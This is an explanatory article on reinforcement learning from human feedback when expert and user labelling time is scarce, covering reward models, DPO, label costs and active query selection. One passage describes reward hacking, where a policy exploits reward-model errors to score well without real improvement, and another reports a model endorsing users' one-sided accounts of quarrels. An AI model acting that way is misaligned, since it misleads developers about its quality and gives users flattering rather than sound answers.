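# Reinforcement learning from human feedback when specialists' and individual users' time is scarce

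## How does a language model learn from human feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it where a good answer is easier to recognise than to define. A program can check the result of a calculation, but no simple test settles whether a story is engaging or a contract clause protects the client, so people have to judge the answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method from a 2017 experiment with Atari games to OpenAI's InstructGPT, which established the usual procedure for language models in 2022, and then to ChatGPT, which made it famous. RLHF is now one of several late stages of training, alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which automatic checks replace the human judge.

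A person only has to read two answers and pick one, but training a model takes many thousands of these choices, and for some of them the only competent judge is a busy professional or the individual user.

### Asking for a comparison

Training begins with a model that already follows instructions because developers have fine-tuned it on examples of good answers. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, which can differ because it draws each piece of text at random from its probabilities. A person reads both answers and picks the better one. This judgement is a *comparison*, the most common kind of *label*, which is any single recorded judgement used in training.

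Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. People also choose between answers more reliably than they score them. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) take up this old finding from psychology in *JudgmentBench*, their study of how lawyers assess AI-written work.

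*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company NVIDIA built an open dataset of more than 40,000 pairs of answers. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-step scale, from one answer being much better to the other being much better, and each justified their choice in a sentence or two. For each pair, the team kept the three judgements that agreed best, and it discarded pairs on which even those three differed widely. Each usable training example therefore required at least three people to read and compare the answers.

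### Turning comparisons into a score

During training, a language model produces far more answers than people could read. Developers therefore use the labels to train a second model, called a *reward model*, to score any answer as the labelers would. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number instead of text.

People supplied choices, though, and the reward model has to supply numbers. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects the two. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. For two answers to the same prompt with scores $r_1$ and $r_2$:

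$$P(\text{answer 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

If two answers score 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1, and the predicted probability that people will pick the higher-scoring answer is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same prediction, so comparisons can establish only the difference between two scores, and the absolute level of a score has no meaning.

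To fit the reward model, developers adjust it until the formula gives high probability to the choices that people in fact made. Write $y_w$ for the answer the person preferred, $y_l$ for the other, $x$ for the prompt and $\sigma(z)$ for $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The quantity to minimise, the loss, is the average over all comparisons of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

In the example, if the person picks the higher-scoring answer, the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, about 0.31, and training moves the scores a little further apart. If the person picks the lower-scoring answer, the loss is about 1.31, and training moves the scores towards each other by a much larger amount.

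### Training the policy against the score

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the language model under training is the *policy*, a rule for producing answers. The policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The people who gave the labels take no part in this step. Training aims to maximise

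$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers. The second penalizes the policy $\pi$ for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far it has moved. The divergence is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities become more different. A larger $\beta$ makes the penalty stronger.

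The penalty is necessary because the reward model only approximates people's judgments, and does so best on answers similar to those they saw. On less similar answers it makes mistakes, and training without the penalty tends to produce answers that exploit them. The policy then scores well without improving in the way its developers intended, which is known as *reward hacking*. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, measured this effect on four public datasets, using a separate reference model to judge quality. As their policies moved away from the starting model, quality first rose and then fell.

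The objective has an exact solution. Under the best policy, each answer's probability is its probability under the starting model multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often and their scores differ by 1. The best policy gives the higher-scoring answer about 7.4 times as often as the other when $\beta = 0.5$, but only about 1.6 times as often when $\beta = 2$.

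This solution also allows a shortcut, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the relation round. If a policy is the best one for some reward, then the score of an answer must equal $\beta\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a comparison share a prompt, so the constant cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula leaves a loss that contains only the policy and the starting model:

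$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Minimising the DPO loss makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones than they were in the starting model. DPO is simpler than the full procedure and takes less computation. It may work less well when labels are scarce, since a separate reward model can score new answers without anyone reading them. Liu and colleagues conclude that a reward model can be the better choice when the number of labels is the main constraint.

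### Offline and online training

Developers can collect all the labels before training (*offline*) or keep collecting new ones on the current policy's own answers while it trains (*online*). *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes three procedures. The offline procedure gathers every comparison on answers from the starting model, fits the reward model and then trains the policy. The periodic procedure pauses after every 25,600 comparisons, retrains both models from their starting points on everything gathered so far, and takes the next answers from the improved policy. The online procedure adjusts both models slightly after every 64 comparisons.

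The timing matters because an improving policy soon stops producing the kind of answer that people judged at the start. Old labels may show that a muddled answer beats an incoherent one, which helps little once the policy produces neither. Tang and colleagues found that online training generally gave better results than offline training at equal drift, and that it reached a higher peak on all four datasets. But they used "online" in a narrower sense, in which a model trained on the same old labels, rather than a person, judged the policy's new answers. Their result therefore shows that fresh answers help even without fresh human labels, but not how much fresh labels would add.

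*Humanline* (2025) notes that online training takes more computing and is less stable than offline training. If people give the labels, they also have to be available while the training runs, which is easier to arrange with paid crowdworkers than with surgeons.

### How little one comparison tells

A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information, as much as the result of a fair coin toss. It carries less when the outcome is predictable. If the probability of one outcome is $p$, the expected information in bits is

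$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The information is exactly 1 bit at $p=0.5$ and 0.84 bits for the pair with scores of 1.2 and 0.2. If the scores differ by 4, the probability rises to 0.98 and the information drops to 0.13 bits, although the person has just as much to read. Such a comparison also contributes less to fitting a reward model. In the analysis by Liu and colleagues, a comparison counts in proportion to $p(1-p)$, so for answers that differ equally in their measured features, a comparison at $p=0.98$ counts about a fourteenth as much as one at $p=0.5$.

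A label saying which of two answers a person prefers can carry at most one bit of information, and noise keeps most labels well below that. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want a model to use what it remembers about them, participants judged 75 pairs twice and preferred the same answer both times in 68% of cases. If each judgement independently had an 80% chance of matching the person's settled preference, the two judgements would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). A label with that accuracy carries only about 0.28 bits about the person's settled preference.

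Noise also means that asking people to compare two answers may not be useful even when the reward model gives each an even chance of being preferred. Another label improves the reward model a good deal if the outcome is hard to predict because the model has seen few labels on answers of that kind, but hardly at all if the outcome is hard to predict because people have no firm preference between the two. Uncertainty that more labels would reduce is called *epistemic uncertainty*, and methods for choosing which comparisons to ask for try to find it.

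Asking how strongly a person prefers an answer can increase the information each comparison provides. A six-step scale could in principle carry 2.6 bits. The stated strength does seem informative, since in the repeated judgements just described, people stood by 74% of their "much better" choices and 59% of their "slightly better" ones. The standard loss discards this information. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) proposes a loss that uses it, but practical experience is mixed. Lambert recounts that Meta built preference strength into the reward model for Llama 2 and removed it for Llama 3, after the benefit had shrunk with scale.

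### Win rate and data efficiency

Researchers usually judge how well a method uses its labels by the trained model's *win rate*, which is how often a judge prefers that model's answers to those of a fixed baseline. A win rate of 50% means the two models do equally well. Asghari and colleagues computed win rates on 1,000 prompts held out of training, with the same model before any RLHF as the baseline. Their judge was a *simulated rater*, a model that stands in for human raters.

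A win rate means little unless readers know what the model was compared with. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, compares models' work with that of experienced professionals, so a 50% win rate there is a far greater achievement than 50% against an untuned model. When the judges are people, measuring a win rate also takes up their time. Even with 400 judgements, chance alone can shift a win rate near 50% by about five percentage points in either direction.

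*Data efficiency* compares the number of labels that two methods need to reach the same performance:

$$\text{data efficiency}=\frac{\text{labels the reference method needs}}{\text{labels the new method needs}}$$

Asghari and colleagues report that their best method performed as well with fewer than 20,000 labels as offline training did with 200,000, a more than tenfold reduction. This ratio can be larger or smaller at other levels of performance. It also depends on the reference method, because any method seems to need few labels when compared with a poor one.

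### Labels and hours

Data efficiency is measured in labels, but one label can take anywhere from seconds to more than an hour. In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025), a small experiment, the five annotators who made plain two-way choices took about 45 seconds for each. The same kind of choice took about seven minutes in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), where the questions were deliberately hard and the answers long. The professionals who graded work for Patwardhan and colleagues took more than an hour per comparison on average. They were comparing deliverables that take an expert about seven hours to produce, and often had to read several reference files first.

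Collecting 20,000 comparisons takes 250 hours if each one takes 45 seconds. If each takes an hour, the total is 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person, and any difference in hourly pay would come on top of that. Needing a tenth as many labels would be convenient when a comparison takes 45 seconds, but might determine whether the project happens when it takes an hour.

The time a comparison takes seems to depend at least as much on the amount of reading and checking as on the reader's profession. The lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues took a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison, much less than the annotators with the hard questions. A specialist may therefore take many times longer than a lay rater (someone without professional knowledge of the subject) or hardly any longer.

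A little more annotation time can also produce many more training pairs. In a second task, the annotators with the hard questions chose between two answers and also marked the passages they liked and disliked in each. This took 455 seconds per pair of answers, only 9% more than the 419 seconds for the choice alone, because most of the time went into reading. A language model then rewrote each disliked passage, and every rewrite gave another pair to train on, so each annotated pair yielded about ten training pairs on average instead of one.

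## Why might alignment need specialists and individual users, and what would their time cost?

In the early years of RLHF, nearly all the labels came from crowdworkers, who are paid by the task online. In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) surveyed the research and found that almost every project on large language models used crowdworkers for training, evaluation or both.

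The argument for collecting labels from specialists and individual users has three premises: lay raters cannot judge some expert work, people legitimately want different things from the same model, and a single reward model fitted to everyone's pooled labels serves neither expert tasks nor users with unusual wishes. If all three are true, developers need labels from people whose time is much harder to get than lay raters' time.

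### What lay raters miss

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, tested whether lay people notice when an answer meant as emotional support endorses someone's version of a quarrel and their verdict on the other person. Such endorsement is sometimes right, but it can harden a mistaken view. The researchers had GPT-5.6 answer Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. Then 94 American adults and two clinically trained raters marked where the answers contained endorsement or other behaviours, such as comforting the person or offering another perspective. About three lay raters marked each answer, and the lay majority caught 18 of the 30 endorsements that both trained raters had marked (60%).

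Those lay raters had a list of behaviours to look for, unlike people who give ordinary preference labels. When they rated only helpfulness, the difference disappeared. GPT-5.6 endorsed more when told to answer as a close friend than as a therapist, yet the average ratings were 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist on a scale from 0 to 4. Such ratings would give a reward model almost no training signal to favour answers with less endorsement.

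Thirty instances is a small sample, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The two trained raters also had trouble with endorsement. Their agreement on it was 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The study shows that lay raters overlook something specialists notice, but not how much this matters, because it did not measure whether endorsement harmed anyone.

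Averaging the ratings of more lay raters reduces their individual mistakes but not the ones they share. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), the median agreement between crowdworkers and experts was only 0.33 on a similar scale, and crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that when crowdworkers rated text for qualities such as fluency and relevance, they agreed with one another at about 0.5, but their agreement with experts was 0.25 or less.

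Some expert work is easier to judge than this suggests. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to 70 real questions about medicines. All three preferred the physicians' answers at least 97% of the time, so the expert's preferences added almost nothing. They agreed much less about factual accuracy. The expert found errors in 39 of ChatGPT's 70 answers, the beginner in 32 and the advanced evaluator in 23. Expertise seems to matter most when two answers are similar in general quality but differ in a detail, which is common in RLHF because both answers usually come from the same model.

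### Different wishes or noise?

People want different things. A beginner may want every step of a repair spelled out, while a mechanic may want only the torque setting. But Kirk and colleagues found that research on human feedback often assumed that preferences are universal and stable. This assumption also affects how developers clean their data. The HelpSteer3 team discarded pairs on which raters differed widely, which is sensible if disagreement is error but loses evidence about their preferences if the raters wanted different things.

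It is less clear how much of the disagreement reflects real differences between people. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers assessed how well AI assistants' answers supported the user's agency. Agreement between individual workers and the average of the others was only 0.32. That figure reflects carelessness and misunderstanding as well as different standards, and the repeated judgements described earlier showed that people do not fully agree even with themselves. A fair test would be to ask the same people the same questions twice, then compare how often they agree with themselves and with each other. If the two rates were close, there would be few individual differences for a personal reward model (one fitted to a single user's preferences) to learn.

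Personal feedback can also work against specialist feedback. Someone who is angry with a sister may well prefer the answer that takes their side, which is what the clinically trained raters were flagging. Training on that user's choices would teach the model to do this more. Developers can let users judge the length and tone of answers and let doctors judge drug doses, but emotional support is harder to divide between users and specialists.

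### What pooling does to a reward model

Training on pooled labels can leave some users with answers they don't want. Suppose 60% of users always prefer a short answer to a certain prompt and 40% always prefer a detailed one. The pooled labels favour the short answer with probability 0.6, so the difference in scores under the Bradley–Terry model is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy gives the short answer $e^{0.405/0.1}$, or about 58, times as often as the detailed one. The 40% who prefer the detailed answer would then get it less than 2% of the time.

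Pooling labels can also let lay raters outvote specialists. Suppose lay raters pick the sounder of two legal answers only 40% of the time, because the unsound one reads better, and lawyers pick it 90% of the time. If lawyers supply a tenth of the labels, the sounder answer wins $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.4 = 45\%$ of the comparisons, and the reward model gives it the lower score. Lawyers would have to supply more than a fifth of the labels for the sounder answer to score higher.

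A developer can fix the legal problem fairly simply, though, by sending legal prompts to lawyers and medical prompts to doctors. It can still train one reward model on all the labels, because the model's input includes the prompt as well as the answer. The premise about averaging is therefore weak for specialist work, where the important choice is who labels which prompts. It is much stronger for users, because two people can type the same prompt and want different answers, and a single reward model cannot satisfy both unless it has information about who is asking.

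### Could developers do without these labels?

In programming, automatic checks have already replaced much human judgement, but most other professional work has no such checks. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), the Chinese version of a feature from The Verge and New York Magazine, reports that AI companies have responded by paying professionals billions of dollars in total to write detailed criteria for good work. In those fields, specialists spend less time choosing between answers and more time defining a good one.

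Specialists still supply hard problems in fields where answers can be checked, but this too is getting more difficult. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* quotes an expert who could find three or four linguistics tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 model couldn't solve, but only one or two that GPT-5 couldn't solve in 2025. The Swedish business site Dagens PS reports that the mathematician Bogdan Grechuk writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then sees ChatGPT answer them in half an hour. When specialists can no longer find fault with a model's answers, their judgments of those answers can do little to improve it.

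AI judges, language models that grade answers in place of people, are another possible substitute. On endorsement, the two AI judges used by Chi and colleagues agreed with the trained raters' average at 0.63 and 0.65, compared with 0.41 for the lay raters' average. On professional work, Patwardhan and colleagues found that an automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. These results suggest that AI judges could replace many lay raters and perhaps some specialists. But the researchers needed a sample labelled by specialists to test the judges, so even good judges don't entirely remove the need for specialist labels.

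Plain instructions are the alternative that takes the least time. A user who wants short answers can ask for them in a sentence. In the experiment on emotional support, telling GPT-5.6 that it was a licensed therapist reduced endorsement somewhat without any new training. Singh (2026), in *Scaling Up AI Alignment*, calls hand-written rules perhaps the simplest approach, but notes that they need much expert input in each field and that models often break them. Instructions also depend on people knowing what to ask for, and a lay rater who does not notice endorsement is unlikely to request less of it.

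Together, these objections considerably reduce the need for specialists and individual users. Specialist judgement still seems necessary for work that no program can check and for testing AI judges in each new field. Comparisons by individual users seem most useful for preferences that people can recognise but would struggle to describe.

### What specialists earn

An industry now supplies specialist labels. The CNN report *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes the work of Alice Chiao, a physician who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She puts questions to a model as a patient or a doctor would, and steps in when an answer is misleading, alarmist or unsafe. She works through Mercor, a company that recruits professionals and sells their work to AI developers. An analyst at the data firm PitchBook told CNN that the industry was worth at least $17 billion.

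Many published pay figures come from Mercor, which has an interest in making specialist labour look attractive and scarce. Dagens PS, drawing on Mercor's website and a Fast Company article, gives a range of $110 to $250 an hour for doctors, which comes from Mercor's own advertisements. Mercor also compiled the figure of $31 an hour for an average AI trainer from three job sites. The highest rate, up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, comes from recruiters' advertisements reported by Bloomberg in October 2026 and summarised by PYMNTS, a payments news site.

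Figures from outside the company are lower or more mixed. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects advertisements from many platforms and calculates each platform's median. Mozibox's *AI Tutoring Compensation* lists what 21 physicians said they earned. This sample is tiny and appears unvetted, but it does not come from a company selling the physicians' labour.

| Work | Dollars an hour | Where the figure comes from |
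|---|---|---|
| Average AI trainer | 31 | Mercor's compilation, in Dagens PS |
| Doctors | 110–250 | Mercor's advertisements, in Dagens PS |
| Medicine and nursing | 37–180 | Lowest and highest platform medians, AITraining.jobs, 4 December 2026 |
| Physicians | 185 (median) | 21 physicians' own reports, Mozibox |
| Lawyers | 60–150 | Mercor's advertisements, in Dagens PS |
| Law | 20–141 | Lowest and highest platform medians, AITraining.jobs, 4 December 2026 |
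| Civil rights attorneys | up to 400 | Recruiters' advertisements, Bloomberg, in PYMNTS |

Mercor offers $50 to $180 an hour on its *Healthcare & Clinical Experts* page. Its *Disease-Area Clinician* listing offers $150 to $230 for creating and critiquing rubrics, the written criteria graders use to mark an answer. A rate of $150 an hour is therefore a reasonable assumption for a specialist, though many advertisements offer far less.

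### How scarce are they?

Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Fast Company that demand for specialists is three to four times what the company can deliver. Mercor sells the specialists' work, so he has a commercial interest in the claim. Foody put the company's network at more than 100,000 professionals, while Mercor advertises "5M+ experts" on its website without explaining the difference.

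Workers' accounts suggest that some kinds of expertise are plentiful. Mercor says it accepts only 1% to 2% of applicants, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*. The same article describes a communications specialist on another contract. The client cut the time allowed for each task while the project's workforce tripled, so workers had to compete for tasks. A writer in the feature published by 凤凰网 lost her first project without warning after two days.

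Both accounts could be true, but of different fields. Many writers and communications specialists have lost other work and are available for labelling, while practising doctors have well-paid alternatives. One doctor told Fast Company that his hourly rate from Mercor matched his medical pay. At that rate, a doctor may label in spare hours but has little reason to see fewer patients.

### A budget for 200,000 comparisons

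Asghari and colleagues used 200,000 comparisons for their offline training. If one person judges each pair and each judgement takes ten minutes, the work takes 33,333 hours and costs about $1.0 million at $31 an hour or $5.0 million at $150. Ten minutes is a round assumption, and measured times vary so much that they affect the total cost more than the hourly rate does.

| Minutes per comparison | Basis | Hours | Cost at $31 | Cost at $150 |
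|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | Lawyers' median, Yang and colleagues | 6,333 | $0.2 million | $0.95 million |
| 7 | Hard questions with long answers, *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* | 23,300 | $0.7 million | $3.5 million |
| 10 | Assumption | 33,333 | $1.0 million | $5.0 million |
| 60 | Professional deliverables, Patwardhan and colleagues (over an hour) | 200,000 | $6.2 million | $30 million |

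The lawyers' row is probably too low because it uses a median, which doesn't reflect how long the slowest cases take, and a budget has to cover those too. Of the measured times, seven minutes is the best substitute for the assumed ten when answers are long and need careful reading. It gives a specialist budget of about $3.5 million.

The $3.5 million would triple if three people judged every pair, as at least three did for HelpSteer3. Recruiters also take a share. Dagens PS reports that Mercor takes in $2 billion a year and pays out more than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year, so clients pay very roughly a third more than the workers receive. Together, these adjustments raise the total to about $14 million. Senior lawyers could cost even more. Yang and colleagues valued the time of attorneys who joined their study through partner firms at $1,000 an hour, compared with $125 for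 those who came through a data company.

Even $14 million is a modest sum for a leading AI developer. At Mercor's published average rate of $111 an hour, its daily payments buy about 36,000 hours of work, more than the 23,300 hours needed for 200,000 seven-minute comparisons. When a task needs one narrow specialty, the time it takes is a bigger problem than the money. Fifty suitable specialists who each gave five hours a week would need about 93 weeks to make those comparisons, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. If each comparison took an hour, they would need 15 years. A tenfold gain in data efficiency would cut the 93 weeks to about nine.

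### One user's time

A developer cannot hire someone else to supply a particular user's preferences. If fitting a personal reward model from scratch took 2,000 comparisons at one minute each, the user would spend 33 hours on it, unpaid and with no benefit until the end. If the answers were long and each comparison took seven minutes, the total would be 233 hours. Some users might accept ten one-minute comparisons when they set up an assistant.

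However, at the 0.28 bits per label estimated earlier, ten comparisons provide at most 2.8 bits of information about a user. That is only enough to pick out one of about seven equally common kinds of user. A system that learns from so few answers therefore needs a lot of prior information about how users differ, and most of it has to come from other people's labels.

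## How can a system choose what to ask, and whom?

Most RLHF projects draw prompts at random and ask people to compare whatever two answers the policy writes, so some labels carry little information. *Active learning* lets the learner choose which cases people label. In RLHF, the learner can choose the prompt, the two answers and, if several people are available, the person who compares them.

### One round of questions

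The best method that Asghari and colleagues tested chooses only the answers. Each round has five steps:

1. The current policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts.
2. A reward model with 100 alternative versions of its last layers gives every answer 100 scores.
3. For each of the 120 possible pairs of answers to a prompt, the Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores into 100 predictions of the rater's choice.
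4. The rater compares the pair whose predictions vary most.
5. The 64 choices update the reward model, which then updates the policy.

The rater still reads only two answers per prompt. The other 14 take computing time but no human time. In the experiment, a simulated rater made the choices, so nobody had to wait while the program picked the pairs.

### How an ensemble shows what more labels would settle

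An ordinary reward model gives each answer one score, which cannot separate epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more labels would reduce, from people's indecision. The two can be separated with an *ensemble*, a group of models trained on the same labels but from different random starting weights. The models' predictions converge where labels are plentiful and stay scattered elsewhere.

Training 100 full reward models would take far too much computation. Asghari and colleagues instead use an *epistemic neural network*, which takes an index as an extra input and gives a different score for each index. A shared language model of nine billion parameters converts the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, and small networks called heads turn that list into scores. Index 0 selects the main head, and indices 1 to 100 select the members of the ensemble. Together, the extra heads add less than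 5% to the number of parameters.

Each member adds the outputs of two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one that learns from the labels. The second network learns to compensate for the first on familiar kinds of answer. It hasn't learned to do so on unfamiliar kinds, so the members' random differences remain visible there.

Suppose every member predicts 0.5 for one pair of answers (the toss-up pair), while for another (the disputed pair) half predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1. The average prediction is 0.5 for both pairs, but the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 0 for the toss-up pair and $0.4^2 = 0.16$ for the disputed pair. Only a label on the disputed pair is likely to teach the model much.

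The same comparison can be made in bits. With $K$ members predicting $p_1,\dots,p_K$ and averaging $\bar p$, the expected information about which members are right is

$$H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k)$$

This is $1-1=0$ bits for the toss-up pair and $1-0.47=0.53$ bits for the disputed pair. If a person then picks the answer that half the members had given a probability of 0.9, Bayes' rule raises the weight on those members from 50% to 90%, and the average prediction moves from 0.5 to 0.82. A choice on the toss-up pair would leave the prediction at 0.5. In practice, training adjusts every member instead of reweighting them, but the effect is similar.

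Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this advantage. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) trained a single-score model and a ten-member ensemble on 40,000 comparisons each. The two predicted individual comparisons about equally well, but the ensemble predicted several comparisons jointly much better. For the disputed pair, for example, the ensemble implies that two raters will agree $0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$ of the time, whereas a plain prediction of 0.5 implies that they will agree half the time.

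Asghari and colleagues illustrate what the method selects with a prompt that asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair of answers with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." The example comes from the start of training, when the heads were still random, so the variance can only reflect how differently the shared network represents two answers, not what people prefer.

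### Rules for choosing the comparison

Maximum variance is one of several selection rules, and they can lead to quite different questions.

| Rule | What it asks about | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum variance | The pair on which the members' predictions differ most | The spread reflects real ignorance, and all ignorance is equally worth removing |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two answers that randomly drawn members rank highest | The spread reflects real ignorance, and only possible best answers matter |
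| Optimistic bound | An answer whose score could plausibly be very high, against some comparison answer | The margin of error is right, and the comparison answer is a useful yardstick |
| Small predicted gap | Pairs with similar scores, leaving out pairs with a large gap | When the model predicts a large gap, it has the order right |
| Diversity | Prompts unlike those already chosen | Prompts that the network represents differently teach different things |

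Maximum variance can waste labels on poor answers. If the ensemble's members all score two answers low but differ on which is worse, the rule may select that pair for comparison, although the policy should produce neither. *Double Thompson sampling* avoids this by drawing a member at random and taking its top-ranked answer, then drawing more members until one ranks a different answer highest. Suppose six of ten members rank answer A highest, three rank B highest and one ranks C highest. Double Thompson sampling will compare A with B about 71% of the time, and will almost never select an answer that no member ranks highest.

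Dwaracherla and colleagues compared the two rules with a simulated rater, choosing each pair from 100 candidate answers. Maximum variance did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, perhaps because it kept collecting information that did not help find the best answers. Yet two years later Asghari and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, returned to maximum variance without reporting a comparison with Thompson sampling. One possible reason is that the earlier experiment never trained the language model itself, so bad candidates kept appearing. A policy that improves during training produces fewer of them, which should make maximum variance less wasteful. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

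Rules that use a single score have no estimate of uncertainty that could correct their mistakes. Dwaracherla and colleagues tracked one prompt for which the simulated rater preferred one of two answers 57.5% of the time. The best single-score rule, which mostly requests feedback on high-scoring answers, came to favor the other answer and kept favoring it. The ensemble's prediction was also wrong for a while, but its margin of error still included the right order, so Thompson sampling kept requesting feedback and the prediction became correct.

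The size of the predicted gap can substitute for an ensemble and takes less computation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) describes a DPO-based method that requests a person's judgment only when the two answers' scores are close. When the gap is large, the method uses the model's own prediction as the label. The main experiment set the threshold at 1.5, so a person judged the pair only if the predicted probability for the higher-scoring answer was below about 82%. (One formula in the paper reverses this condition, but the paper's explanation and results fit the version given here.) If the model is confidently wrong, it trains on its own mistake and no one is asked to correct it.

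This rule also treats the toss-up and disputed pairs alike. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) ranks 100 simulated items with a rule that does the same, favouring pairs with the largest $p(1-p)$. That rule did well in the simulation, where the same items recurred and comparing closely matched items helped to rank them. A language model keeps writing new answers, so it matters less which of two nearly equal answers is better.

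Pairs of answers with a large predicted gap in score are still useful for training the policy. In each round of their online method, Asghari and colleagues also pair the highest-scoring of the 16 answers with the lowest-scoring one, and use the reward model, rather than a person, to label which is better.

### Avoiding the same question twice

Selection rules usually pick a batch of comparisons before any labels come back, so a rule that scores each pair separately may fill the batch with near-duplicates. A label on the disputed pair gives 0.53 bits of information. After that, a label on a nearly identical pair adds only 0.21 bits, but the rule counts both at 0.53.

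Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, found this happening in a collection of summaries of Reddit posts, where many comparisons share a prompt. When they selected by expected information alone, only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct, and the labels were no more useful than randomly chosen ones. Their method, BAL-PM, picks the comparison that maximises

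$$\text{expected information}+w\times\text{entropy of the chosen prompts}$$

where $w$ sets the balance. The entropy term measures how widely the chosen prompts spread through the language model's internal representation. A prompt scores well on it if it lies in a sparse region with few chosen prompts nearby. After each pick the program updates the count of neighbours, which is quick, and it recalculates the expected information only when the batch of labels comes back.

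BAL-PM chose batches in which nearly every prompt was distinct until the supply of about 14,000 prompts ran low, and the reward model needed a third fewer labels than with random selection. The labels came from people who had judged the summaries for an earlier project. But Melo and colleagues tested only the reward model's predictions and did not train a policy. They also warn that nonsensical prompts may look diverse, so BAL-PM could choose gibberish for people to judge.

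Redundancy matters more with larger batches, and the schedules of the people answering partly determine the batch size. The fifty part-time specialists in the earlier budget would make about 2,140 comparisons a week, enough for 33 batches of 64. If they all work on the same afternoon, the program has to choose hundreds of questions before it receives any answers.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that choosing questions only for how informative they are may produce comparisons that people struggle to answer. A specialist may then take longer over each one, so a method that halves the number of labels could save less than half the hours. The rules above count every label equally, however long it takes. Dividing the expected information by the expected reading time would be an obvious improvement, at least where text length predicts reading time reasonably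 well.

### What the theory guarantees

Theorists study these rules as a *contextual duelling bandit* problem. In a bandit problem, a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") by playing them. In the duelling version, the gambler plays two machines at once and sees only which one won. For RLHF, the context is the prompt and the machines are the possible answers. In each round the algorithm picks two answers and, in some versions, decides whether to ask a person which is better. A good algorithm keeps both its *regret* (the total amount by which its answers fall short of the best ones) and its number of questions low.

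Ji and colleagues prove that one such algorithm needs at most about

$$\frac{d^2}{\Delta^2}$$

questions, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the number of features that determine an answer's score, and $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between the score of the best answer and that of any worse one, over all prompts. The number of rounds does not appear, so the algorithm can go on answering prompts indefinitely without asking more than this.

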